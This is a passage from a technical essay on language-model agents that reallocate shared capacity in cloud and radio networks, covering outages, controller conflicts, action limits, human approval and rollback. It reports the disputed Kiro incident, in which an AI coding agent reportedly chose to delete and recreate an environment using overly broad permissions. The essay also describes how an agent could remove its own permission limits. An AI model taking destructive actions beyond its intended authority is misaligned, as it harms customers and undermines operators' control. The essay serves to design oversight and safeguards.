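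These two cases suggest that drawing on unreserved idle capacity may not always be the safest kind of repair. Even if it takes no capacity from another service, it can change how many connections, threads or messages other systems have to handle.

### AWS, October 2025: health checks that removed healthy servers

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two copies of the same program wrote to the same record. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly planned how to spread traffic for the DynamoDB database across load balancers, and three independent copies of a second program applied the plans. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the current one. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a much newer plan that another copy had already applied. The faster copy then deleted outdated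 plans, including the one now in use. This left the database's regional address pointing to nothing for more than two and a half hours, and none of the copies could repair it.

The outage continued after the address was restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew a lease (a time-limited claim) on each server before it could host new virtual machines. There were so many servers that leases expired before the system could finish, and it queued further attempts. Engineers had no established procedure for this loop. Nearly two hours after the database had recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system to clear its queues. Renewing all the leases took more than another hour.

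New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers put some of these machines into service before they could communicate. Health checks alternated between failing and passing, even where the load balancer and the customer's servers were working, so the automation repeatedly removed capacity and restored it. This switching overloaded the health-check system, delaying more checks and causing the automation to withdraw capacity from whole zones.

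Customers whose machines had run normally all night could get connection errors because their load balancers had fewer working parts to carry traffic. Callers to companies that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled the automatic withdrawals, and the connection errors stopped once the healthy capacity was back in service.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it had fixed the race condition between its copies. It also announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. The cap would limit the damage when health checks are wrong, though it would not make them more accurate.

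### What carries over to language-model agents

All of these controllers followed fixed rules, and none was a language-model agent. Most of the rules were sensible for the faults their designers had in mind. For example, copying data when a server disappears is the right response to losing one server, but not when a thousand servers have lost contact for a few minutes.

The retry loop in the B example would behave the same way whether an autoscaler, an engineer or a language model had moved the 10 units. Better reasoning helps only if the agent accounts for how other systems will react, and it may have no information about that. B's latency graph, for example, doesn't show how often its users' software retries. Losing monitoring would also affect an agent at least as badly as it affected AWS's engineers in 2021. If congestion delays its measurements, an agent may take a second action because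 the first seems to have failed.

An agent that queries several systems before each action is much slower than the storage servers of 2011, which acted in milliseconds and in large numbers. The agent is therefore more likely to trigger a chain reaction than to be the part that repeats thousands of times. This may change as agents get faster. *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025) describes small language models running in radio control loops of 82 milliseconds.

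If half of all servers seem to fail within a minute, an agent could also do what a health check cannot: consider whether the checks are at fault, read about similar incidents and ask for help. However, engineers in all four cases could find the faulty rule or bug and change it, whereas a language model's bad decision may not come from any single line of code, and the same model may decide differently next time. Many copies of one model could also make the same mistake at once, much as the storage servers did.

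As of July 2026, the October 2025 outage was still the newest entry in AWS's list of major incident summaries. The list covers only AWS's larger failures, so it would not show smaller incidents involving agents, or incidents at other companies.

### Controllers that work alone and fail together

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is only one form of the problem. They define the underlying fault as a cycle in which each part of a system disturbs another by trying to stabilise itself. In one incident they recount, the air conditioning in a data centre failed and a server overheated. The temperature controller and the load balancer each did their own job without any information about the other's. The temperature controller put the server to sleep, and the load balancer then treated the server as idle and sent it more work, which made it overheat again.

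This is likely to become more common in mobile networks because programs from several companies can control the same equipment. Ameur and colleagues describe two kinds of program allowed by the mobile network specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and manufacturers. An xApp makes adjustments in less than a second, and an rApp sets policy more slowly. Third parties can write both kinds, and both can change how a network divides spectrum, aims its antennas or hands phones from one cell to another.

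O-RAN's specifications sort the possible conflicts into three types:

| Type | What the two programs do | When the operator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Set the same parameter to different values | Before either acts, by comparing their requests |
| Indirect | Change different parameters that affect the same quantity | Beforehand only if someone has recorded the connection |
| Implicit | Pursue different goals with different parameters, and one harms the other's results | Usually only afterwards, from measurements |

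A direct conflict would arise if one program raised the ambulance slice's minimum share to 40% while another kept resetting it to 30%. AWS had this type of conflict outside radio when two copies of a program wrote to the same DNS record, leaving it without a working address for two and a half hours. Direct conflicts are the easiest to prevent, but the check has to happen at the moment of writing, and AWS's came too early to help.

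Two repairs can conflict indirectly. Suppose one cell serves 60 phones and its neighbour serves 40. One program can shift phones to the neighbour by tilting an antenna, and another can do so by changing the signal margin at which phones switch cells. Each calculates that moving 10 phones would balance the load. If both act, 20 phones move and the neighbour becomes the crowded cell. An operator comparing the two requests could miss the conflict because the requests change different parameters.

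Habib and colleagues acknowledge a similar clash in their simulated radio agents. One module might allocate blocks of spectrum to broadband users while another puts cells to sleep to save energy, both within the same decision window. Their supervising agent calls both modules and passes a record of the first module's action to the second. This adds little overhead, but it covers only modules called within the same window. Putting a cell to sleep in the next window can still undo the allocation.

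Interference between cells can cause implicit conflicts. For example, one program might speed up its slice by sending more traffic through one cell, which worsens the signal in the next cell. A second program then gives its own slice more spectrum there, which interferes with the first cell. Hidden connections like this can have severe effects, as the missed radio deadlines in the GPU experiment by Yao and colleagues show.

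Tests of radio programs themselves also provide some evidence. Researchers at Northeastern University ran pairs of them on an emulated network in 2024, using PACIFISTA, a tool that looks for conflicts before deployment. Users lost up to 16% of their throughput even when the two programs had similar goals. Conflicting goals made the network unstable and reduced performance by up to 30%.

### Why controllers oscillate

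The two programs that each moved 10 phones now face the opposite imbalance, 40 phones against 60. If both correct it, the cells return to 60 and 40, and the phones will keep moving back and forth. Suppose the imbalance is e and each controller corrects a fraction k of it. When n controllers act together on the same measurement, the imbalance that remains is

(1 − nk) × e

With k = 1, one controller removes the imbalance in a single step. Two controllers reverse it each round, and three double it each round until something else stops them. With n controllers, the imbalance dies away only if nk is less than 2. A program can therefore pass every test when it runs alone and become unstable when an operator installs a second copy or a competitor's product.

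Smaller corrections let more controllers act together but slow down each one. If each program corrects half the imbalance (k = 0.5), two together balance the cells in one step, while one alone reduces an imbalance of 10 phones to 5, then 2.5. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein used a language model to tune a similar setting on a 5G test network. The model changed the setting whenever a simple controller needed more than two corrections on average to reach its target. After the radio signal worsened, the model raised the setting in steps from 0.3 to 1.5. Such tuning suits a controller that acts alone, but if a second one acted on the same slice, a previously safe value could cause oscillation.

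A single controller can cause the same result by acting again before its measurements reflect its last action. Suppose an agent measures A's p99 over the past minute, checks it every 20 seconds and moves 10 units from B whenever it exceeds 250 ms. The first move is enough to repair A, but 20 seconds later two thirds of the measured requests date from before the move. The p99 is still about 420 ms, so the agent moves another 10 units. After 40 seconds the p99 is about 350 ms, and the agent moves 10 more. B now has 70 units for a load of 70, and its queue will grow without limit.

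Differences in speed between actions can also cause oscillation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were too busy to send their signals on time. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. When the new servers started, there were too few of them, so they too became overloaded and missed their signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

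### What the remedies cost

Waiting after each action lets the measurements reflect its effect. In the example of A's p99, a one-minute pause would have prevented the second and third moves. But if the first move is too small, waiting delays the repair. With 90 requests a second and 100 units, A has about 7.4 late requests a second, so waiting an extra minute can add as many as 440 late requests.

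Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the cluster manager to delay more selectively. It wakes replacements immediately but delays putting servers to sleep. The delay must be longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a signal, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The researchers proved that the manager then always recovers once the crashes have stopped, even if its designers don't know why servers miss their signals.

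In the meantime, the manager leaves servers that have actually failed in the pool for over a minute, and users may keep reaching them. The proof also depends on a reliable estimate of waking time. In October 2025, new AWS machines could start but then wait a long time for a working network connection, so an estimate based on normal days would have been much too short. The general rule still suits reallocation well, because an agent that moves B to another machine can keep the old copy running until the new one answers requests, though this briefly uses twice the capacity.

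Using one threshold for moving capacity and a lower one for returning it prevents constant switching. A needs extra capacity once its load passes about 81.6 requests a second. If the load drifts between 78 and 84 all afternoon, an agent with a single threshold will move 10 units back and forth each time the load crosses it. An agent that returns the units only when A's load falls below 75 makes one move. The drawback is that B goes without the 10 units all afternoon, although A needs them only part of the time. Habib and colleagues combine a small margin, for example two percentage points, with a minimum duration. Their system rejects a request for more resources if the slice is already meeting its targets and another type of traffic is forecast to dominate the network for several minutes.

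A lock that allows only one writer at a time prevents direct conflicts, and STRATUS, a research system of repair agents, has one. Urgent repairs then have to wait for slow ones, however, and a stalled writer blocks all the others. Engineers often make locks expire for that reason, but a stalled writer may then resume and carry out an outdated plan, as AWS's slow program did without a lock. The system that receives the change should therefore check, at the time of the write, that the plan is still current. A lock also doesn't prevent indirect conflicts if each program locks only its own parameter, or if two programs take turns undoing each other's work.

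A coordinator that approves or combines all requests can handle indirect conflicts, provided it has a good enough model of how parameters affect one another. It adds delay to every decision, and someone has to update the model when vendors change their products. It can coordinate only the controllers that report to it, which usually excludes a cloud customer's own autoscaler. The autoscaler's effects may therefore appear to the provider's coordinator only as unexplained changes in load. A coordinator's mistakes can also affect everyone at once. AWS used a single regional plan for DynamoDB's traffic because this made shared capacity easier to manage. When the plan disappeared, the regional address disappeared for all the customers who used it.

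Customers' agents can negotiate how to divide resources among themselves. In the system built by Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, language-model agents bargain over service levels on behalf of the companies that share a radio network. An optimisation program calculates a range for the bids, because language models alone make too many numerical errors. In the study's experiments, agents paired with such programs made about a fifth as many errors as language models alone. In a demonstration on the 5G test network, the approach reduced excess use of radio resources by about 44%. This saving in spectrum does not by itself show that every customer's service stayed as good.

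Bargaining takes several rounds of messages, so it suits agreements made in advance better than repairs during an incident. Agents may also gain by overstating what their customers need, unless the operator can check their claims against measured traffic. An agreement that benefits every participant can still harm customers who were not represented. For example, agents for a broadcaster and a bank might divide a cell's spare spectrum between them when no agent represents a clinic with an ordinary mobile connection.

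## Limits on what the agent may do alone

Operators can let an agent act without asking for approval and still restrict the kinds, sizes and rates of its actions. Engineers call these restrictions an action envelope. A separate program should enforce the envelope, because an agent that misjudges the network may also misjudge its own limits. A gate is a check, run outside the agent, that a change must pass before it reaches the network.

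### A floor for the donor

In the worked example, a service needs 18.4 units of headroom to keep its p99 latency under 250 ms. A donor's capacity therefore has to satisfy

C ≥ L + 18.4

where L is the highest load the donor will receive before it gets its capacity back. The right-hand side is the donor's floor, and the agent may take only what lies above it.

At today's load of 70 requests a second, service B needs at least 88.4 units and can spare 11.6. Service A needs 8.4 more, which B can safely supply. If the operator expects B's load to peak at 78, B needs at least 96.4 units and can spare only 3.6. That would leave A 4.8 units short, so no transfer from B alone would keep both services within their objectives.

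The agent then has three options. It can look for the missing 4.8 units elsewhere, for example on an idle machine that nobody has reserved. It can limit A's load by turning away 4.8 of A's 90 requests a second. Or it can call a person.

| Highest load expected for B | B's floor | B can spare | A still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78.4 | 21.6 | Nothing |
| 70 | 88.4 | 11.6 | Nothing |
| 73 | 91.4 | 8.6 | Nothing |
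| 74 | 92.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 78 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 82 | 100.4 | Nothing | 8.4 |

B can spare enough units for A at 73 requests a second but not at 74, and few forecasts are that accurate. Suppose again that B's load in its busiest hour averages 70 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 4. An agent that planned for the average would take 8.4 units from B, and B would miss its objective on more than one day in five. If the agent planned for a load that B exceeds on only one day in twenty, about 76.6 requests a second, B could spare only 5 units, which is too few for A.

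Borrowing capacity for a shorter time makes more moves safe, because the forecast has to cover only that time. If B's load will stay below 60 for the next half hour, B can spare 21.6 units, as long as something reliably returns them when the half hour ends.

The p99-based floor uses a figure of 18.4 from the simplest queue model, which an operator should replace with measurements of each service. The figure also holds only under a steady load. The 10-unit move kept B above its floor at a load of 70, but it cut the longest burst B could survive from about 20 seconds to 6. Services whose clients retry requests may need a higher floor. Best-effort customers have no latency target, so the operator has to choose one for them.

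### What the rest of the envelope prevents

A limit on the rate of action prevents hasty repeats, like the three moves in 40 seconds that took 30 units from B in the earlier example. A limit on the size of each move would still allow six moves of 5 units, which also use up all of B's headroom, so the operator needs a cap on the total taken from each donor as well. These limits also slow down good repairs. With a maximum of 5 units per move and a two-minute wait between moves, A gets its 8.4 units in two steps, and about 250 of its requests are late during the wait.

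A limit on the number of customers affected can rule out the repair that slows each service least. Taking 0.84 units from each of ten services like B would raise their p99 from 154 to 158 ms, whereas taking all 8.4 from B raises it to 213 ms. The limit is there because the agent may make a mistake. If it misplaces a decimal point and leaves each donor with a tenth of its capacity, a limit of one donor means that one service fails instead of ten. The limit should count everyone the change could affect, including the owners of pods that Kubernetes might evict.

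The agent should never take resources from certain services, such as the network slice used by ambulances or the monitoring system the agent depends on. Locking these services' settings doesn't protect them fully, because raising another slice's minimum share can still leave them short of capacity in an emergency. The gate should therefore calculate how much capacity each protected service could still obtain after the change.

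A time limit returns capacity taken from another customer unless someone renews the arrangement. It prevents a forgotten repair from causing an outage a week later, when that customer's traffic grows. The system that controls the capacity should enforce the limit, because the agent may have crashed by then. It should also warn someone shortly before the limit expires, since the repaired service will fail again if its original problem remains.

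Operators can also limit the form of the agent's commands. Unlike a general command line, which accepts almost any text, a typed command accepts only certain fields with permitted values, such as a donor from a list, a number of units up to 5 and a duration up to 60 minutes. Bilal and colleagues recommend typed, restricted tools and advise against broad command-line access by default. However, these restrictions prevent the agent from carrying out repairs that nobody foresaw, and the ability to do so was one of the main reasons for using a language model.

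Even a well-formed command can do harm if the agent sends it twice. If the agent orders a transfer of 8.4 units and repeats the order because the confirmation was lost, B loses 16.8 units and its p99 rises to 349 ms. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, propose giving each order an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats it, so that the receiving system applies it only once. They also propose recording how old the agent's observations were when it made its plan, so that a gate can block plans based on outdated readings.

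Erman and colleagues also warn that if the service that checks policies goes down, an operator might let repairs continue without it as a fallback. They would allow a restricted mode that relies on a stored policy decision that is still valid, but they would not allow safeguards to be silently weakened. Their paper contributes a design and a method for validating it, so how well the design works in practice is still unknown.

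### Trying a small part first, and knowing when to stop

Engineers often apply a change to a small part of a service before the rest. This works well when the parts are alike. For example, an operator can adjust one radio cell out of fifty and see how its neighbours respond. Small trials work less well when capacity comes from a single donor, because the donor's latency rises faster as its headroom shrinks. Moving 2 units from B adds 11 ms to its p99. In proportion, moving 8.4 units would add 46 ms, but it actually adds 60 ms. Even the 11 ms increase would be hard to see, since chance alone typically shifts B's one-minute p99 by 5 ms or more.

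Making a change in steps can also create unsafe intermediate states. Bilal and colleagues require every intermediate state to meet the same conditions as the final one. Suppose B runs on four machines of 25 units each, and the agent shrinks each to 22.9 units by restarting them one after another. B ends with 91.6 units and a p99 of 213 ms, which is acceptable. But during the first restart it has only 75 units, so its p99 rises towards 921 ms. During the last restart it has 68.7 units for a load of 70, so its queue grows until the machine returns.

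Stop rules define when an agent must give up and hand over to a person. Bilal and colleagues list several conditions, including a failed gate, missing evidence, observations that keep contradicting each other, and an exhausted budget. Budgets can cover time, the cost of tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, and the risk of breaking a rule. To estimate that risk, the operator has to use an independent judge to measure how often the agent's actions break rules across a defined set of incidents, rather than rely on the language model's own estimate of its confidence.

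Budgets also don't guarantee that the agent will stop. It could keep producing empty plans, or the same plan, forever if doing so used up no budget. The operator therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and count empty plans as attempts.

### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues combine such limits in what they call an operational assurance contract. For each level of autonomy k, it has five parts:

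C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

T is the set of permitted tools, R the required evidence, G the gates, U the duties for rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and B the budgets. They define four levels, which are separate from TM Forum's scale of 0 to 5:

| Level | Tools | Evidence | Gates | Rollout and records | Budgets and measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summaries, suggested queries | Observations with their sources | Citations, removal of sensitive data, rate limits | A record of the evidence | Few tool calls, few false citations |
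| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools | Competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Stop rules, handover to people, no unsupervised changes | A report that includes rejected explanations | Limited time to a diagnosis |
| Planner-executor | Also drafting changes and making approved, safe ones | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence for rollback | Checks of policy and of conditions that must always hold | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation afterwards | Limits on risk and time |
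| Closed loop | Continuous reading and acting within a narrow envelope | Continuous monitoring and evidence of recovery | Strict envelope, automatic rollback, regular audits | Signed log, scheduled review of repeated actions | Limits on how often it acts, long-term stability |

For A and B, a closed-loop contract might let the agent move up to 5 units at a time from listed donors. The contract would require load readings less than a minute old and a forecast for each donor, and a gate would reject any move that took a donor below its floor. The capacity would return to the donor after 30 minutes, and the agent would have to stop after three moves in an hour.

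The contract covers how the agent worked as well as the outcome. An agent that moved 8.4 units without checking B's forecast would have broken the contract, even if B's traffic happened to stay low. The weight given to evidence also depends on its source. Verified network maps and formal policies are authoritative, manuals and trouble tickets are advisory, and chat logs and text from outside are untrusted. Under this rule, a message in which A's owner claims B is idle couldn't justify taking B's capacity.

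Bilal and colleagues suggest gate conditions for cloud services, including a minimum probability that p99 latency will stay within its limit and a maximum number of affected users. The operator has to apply the latency condition to A and to every donor. Bilal and colleagues also point out that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties in its model.

The contract is a proposed template for designing and reporting on agents, and nobody has tested it as a complete system. In the literature up to August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found 13 systems that used a language-model agent in network or IT operations. Eight were read-only, and five could propose or make limited changes. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

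### A score for the risk of a change

The same survey suggests a simple risk score for deciding whether an agent may proceed alone:

Risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast stands for blast radius, which is everything a change could affect if it went wrong. Novelty is the distance from changes that are known to be safe. Coverage is the extent to which tests exercise the settings and behaviour that the change touches, so tests of other settings don't count. The Greek letters are weights. The gate lets a change through if it passes the policy checks, passes verification and scores no higher than the threshold for the agent's level.

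Bilal and colleagues do not set values for the weights or the threshold. For example, an operator with 20 customers on its shared equipment might use weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.3. The agent can relieve A by taking 8.4 units from B, as it has often done before. It can also send 8.4 of A's requests per second to idle servers in another city, over a link that carries other customers' traffic.

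| | Take 8.4 units from B | Send requests to another city |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | 0.1 (2 of 20 customers) | 0.6 (12 of 20) |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Risk | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.62 |

The agent may take the units from B, but it needs a person's approval to use the other city. That seems sensible, although it depends heavily on numbers that somebody had to choose.

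Because the score is a sum, familiarity can offset a large blast radius. If blast radius has a weight of 0.2 and testing and familiarity have weights of 0.4 each, a fully tested, familiar change that could affect every customer scores only 0.2 and passes. Routine changes can still cause outages, as in April 2011, when a routine capacity upgrade started an AWS outage. A separate cap on blast radius would stop such changes from passing.

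The score also does not account for how much capacity the donor can spare. Taking 8.4 units from B scores 0.10 whether B's load is about to peak at 70 or at 78, but at 78 the move makes B miss its objective. The verification step therefore has to check the donor's floor, so that a low score cannot outweigh it.

### Testing the change in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a network that the operator keeps up to date with measurements. The agent can try a change in the twin first and see which services slow down, without affecting customers. Outshift, Cisco's incubator, reports that agents working with such a twin recreated and prevented an outage that had affected customers of the Swiss operator Swisscom. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about the outage. It would be harder to use a twin to catch an outage that nobody had seen without also blocking many harmless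 changes.

TelcoTitans describes an industry project involving Vodafone in which software simulates a proposed rule for network access and logs the result without applying it. A person then has to approve the rule before it goes live.

A twin can be wrong because its data are old. If it still has B's load at 70 when the load has risen to 78, it predicts a p99 of 213 ms after the 8.4-unit move, but the real figure will be 339 ms. A twin can also leave out one of the ways services affect each other. Suppose the move lets A's program use more memory bandwidth, and B's requests take 10% longer to process as a result. B's p99 then rises to about 347 ms, but a twin that models only processor capacity still predicts 213 ms.

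Reactions by other people and programs, such as retries and scaling by customers' own autoscalers, are probably the hardest part to simulate. A digital twin can also miss hidden faults. One built from the intended design would have shown AWS's programs backing off correctly in December 2021, when a hidden fault kept them from doing so.

Operators can measure some of this error by comparing the twin's past predictions with what happened. Suppose B's actual p99 has been up to 20% higher than predicted. The gate should then require a prediction of no more than 208 ms, which leaves B with only 7.9 units to spare. A needs 8.4, so this margin for error rules out the move. Records of past changes can also supply a second estimate. Bilal and colleagues cite studies of mobile networks that used causal models to work out how earlier changes in antenna power or cell-switching rules affected performance.

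A failed simulation is a good reason to stop a change, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the change is safe, because the digital twin may lack the connection that will cause trouble.

### Human approval

Reviewers may know things that are missing from the agent's data, such as that B belongs to a clinic, but they can use that knowledge only if they can see from the request that B is involved. Bilal and colleagues want the reviewer to receive a structured file instead of the agent's chat transcript. The file contains the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the plan for a small trial, the rollback conditions and links to the evidence.

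For a reallocation, the file should also name the donors and show what each would lose. A useful request to move 8.4 units from B to A for 30 minutes would include the expected rise in B's p99 from 154 to 213 ms and a warning that B will miss its objective if its load passes 73. A reviewer who sees only a request to add 8.4 units to A has little reason to refuse.

Reviewers can slip into approving requests without reading them because most requests are fine. Suppose the agent sends 40 requests a week and one in 200 would cause harm. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time and make a mistake about once every five weeks. Better documentation for each request doesn't solve this by itself. The operator can also require approval less often, so that each request gets more attention, and mix in test requests with known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

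Reading a change before approving it matters most where approval is the only human step, because if the approver doesn't read it, nobody has checked the change. AWS, for example, describes a pipeline in which its operations agent diagnoses an incident, the coding tool Kiro changes the software, and a person approves the change before the pipeline deploys it.

A ten-minute wait for approval also adds about 4,400 late requests, because about 7.4 of A's requests a second are late while A is slow. Suppose a harmful move makes all of B's requests fail for ten minutes, which is 42,000 requests. Even if the reviewer catches every harmful move, approval prevents more failed requests than it adds late ones only if more than about one move in ten would be harmful. If a harmful move could start a four-hour outage, that threshold falls to about one move in 230.

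Because this calculation is a total, A's gains can offset B's losses. It also counts a late request as equal to a failed one. An operator could reasonably require approval more often than the calculation implies.

Delay also matters in real networks. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that RAN Guardian cut the time to manage major events from hours to about a minute. Waiting ten minutes for approval of each action would lose much of that gain.

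The agent can reduce the harm done while it waits for approval by making the part of the repair that is already within its limits. If B's load is allowed to peak at 78, the agent can move 3.6 units at once and ask a reviewer to approve the rest. This cuts A's late requests from 7.4 to about 3 a second during the review. If nobody answers, the agent should not make the rest of the change, and the request should go to someone else.

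### Which changes companies leave to people

Deutsche Telekom lets its agents make most decisions. At an industry forum in 2025, senior vice president Ahmed Hafez said that the company gives an agent a finite list of safe actions to choose from. People monitor the results and can stop the agent at any point, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). The agent also logs its actions and their results. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that the company is moving towards more autonomous networks but still requires people to approve critical changes.

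A finite list of permitted actions prevents an agent from inventing a dangerous one, but few reallocations are safe at all times. For example, moving 8.4 units from B is safe at a load of 70 and harmful at 78. Each action on the list therefore needs conditions for when the agent may take it.

How well an approval requirement for "critical changes" protects other customers depends on how "critical" is defined. If it means changes to central equipment, an agent could shift phones between two ordinary cells without approval, even if a clinic's video calls failed as a result. A definition based on what customers might lose by giving up capacity would cover that case.

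In Red Hat's demonstration of its automation software, the agent looks for an existing repair script and runs it without asking. If there is none, a language model writes one, and a person checks it before it runs. This focuses human review on the least tested code, but an old script can still do harm if it takes capacity from a donor that has become busier since somebody approved the script.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main modes for changes to cloud infrastructure. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. The mode is separate from the agent's permissions, and both must allow a change. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure. It also suggests starting in Review mode and switching to Autonomous once the customer is confident in the pattern.

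It takes many harmless moves to show that an agent rarely causes harm. After 50 approved moves without harm, the true share of harmful moves could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 230 would take nearly 700 moves without harm. These would all need to be made under conditions similar to those in which the agent will act alone, because a harmless record on quiet nights is weak evidence that moves will be safe during a football final.

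AWS has no autonomous mode for its agent's directed actions, so a person has to approve every change. According to AWS, the approval request shows the exact operation, the resource it targets and the rollback steps. If the resource belongs to customer A, the reviewer may have to find out separately who else depends on the same capacity. The agent checks beforehand that the action is safe to apply and afterwards that the problem is gone, but an action that solves customer A's problem can start one for customer B.

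Some of the agent's limits hold even if a person approves a change. Takayama notes that the agent will not modify permissions boundaries, which are AWS settings that cap what a role can do. The reason is that these boundaries also constrain the agent, so one careless approval could let it remove its own limits.

### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

A dispute over an interruption at AWS shows how approval and permissions can fail together. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make certain changes the previous December. Kiro can act on a user's behalf, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

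Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or person working by hand could have caused the same problem with the same role.

The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who described at least two outages and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

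Both accounts of the December interruption are consistent with an agent taking a destructive step that its permissions should have blocked. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence but did not deny that the engineer was using Kiro. It told reporters that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but they are a greater risk with an agent than with a fixed script. A script uses only the permissions its author had in mind, while an agent chooses among all the actions its permissions allow, so it is more likely to use a permission that nobody meant to grant.

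An agent that reallocates resources could inherit an engineer's permissions, as the agent in the Amazon interruption did, although that interruption did not involve moving capacity between customers. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, so a second person checks a user's access to a live service. Giving the agent its own role, without permission to delete anything, would have blocked the reported action even if both people had missed it.

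## Rollback and what it cannot undo

Rollback restores the earlier values of the settings that an action changed. Recovery is the service's return to normal, which can take much longer. Compensation is a new action that makes up for the effects of an earlier one.

Rollback, recovery and compensation can all happen in one incident. In the earlier example of the television programme, the agent moved 10 units from service B to service A, leaving B with a backlog of 18,000 requests. Rolling back the move takes seconds and raises B's capacity from 90 to 100 units. With a load of 70, B then clears 30 backlogged requests a second, so recovery takes another ten minutes. If the agent also lends B 20 units from an idle machine, B clears 50 a second and recovers in six minutes. That loan is compensation because B did not have those 20 units before the incident, and a service credit for B's owner would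 also be compensation.

The idea of compensation comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long database operation into shorter steps so that other users' operations can run in between. If a later step fails, the database runs a compensating step for each completed step. This doesn't necessarily restore the old data. To cancel a seat on a flight, for example, an airline subtracts one from the number of booked seats. If it restored the number saved before the booking, the count would leave out any seats booked since.

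*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* treats plain undo as the simplest kind of compensation. For shared capacity, distinguishing undo from compensation is useful because an agent can roll back using only saved settings, but it can compensate a customer only if it knows what that customer lost.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes agents that only correct their own stored facts, so even fewer works cover agents that can reverse an effect on the outside world.

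### The working parts

A rollback needs a saved state to return to, a trigger that starts it, an observation window during which the trigger is active, and a rule for what happens if nobody confirms the change.

The agent can save either the old values or the change it made. The choice matters when somebody else changes the same setting. Suppose that after the 10-unit move an engineer gives B 5 spare units, so that B has 95. Writing back the old value sets B to 100 and removes the engineer's 5 units. Reversing the change adds 10 and gives B the correct 105.

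Reversing a change is riskier than writing back the old value if the agent repeats the order after a lost confirmation. A second reversal takes another 10 units from A, whereas writing the old value twice does no harm. The identifiers that Erman and colleagues propose for repeated orders would prevent the second reversal if the receiving system checks them.

Agents often fail to recover when the confirmation of an action is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on tasks such as payments and database changes. The agents completed 83.5% of the trials when nothing went wrong. When the action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that just tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Identifiers eliminated duplicates in the three test workflows where the receiving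 system used them, but had no effect where it ignored them. Larger commercial models showed the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

The saved state that a rollback restores can also be faulty. On 29 October 2025 Azure Front Door, the Microsoft network that carries traffic to many companies' websites, failed worldwide. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) attributes the failure to a faulty configuration that passed every health check because the crash it caused came later, in a delayed clean-up step. By then the configuration had spread globally and become part of the saved "last known good" version. According to InfoQ's timeline, engineers blocked further changes at 17:30 and began the rollback at 17:40. But servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft also moved traffic back gradually to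 avoid overloading the returning servers, according to a statement quoted by The Stack.

Microsoft has since made it easier to go back to any earlier saved version, not just the latest. It now expects this software to recover from a typical crash in under a second.

The rollback trigger has to cover every service that gave up resources as well as the one that received them. Otherwise, the agent will keep a move that repairs the receiving service but breaks a donor. The trigger also needs each donor's latency from before the move to distinguish a new problem from an existing one.

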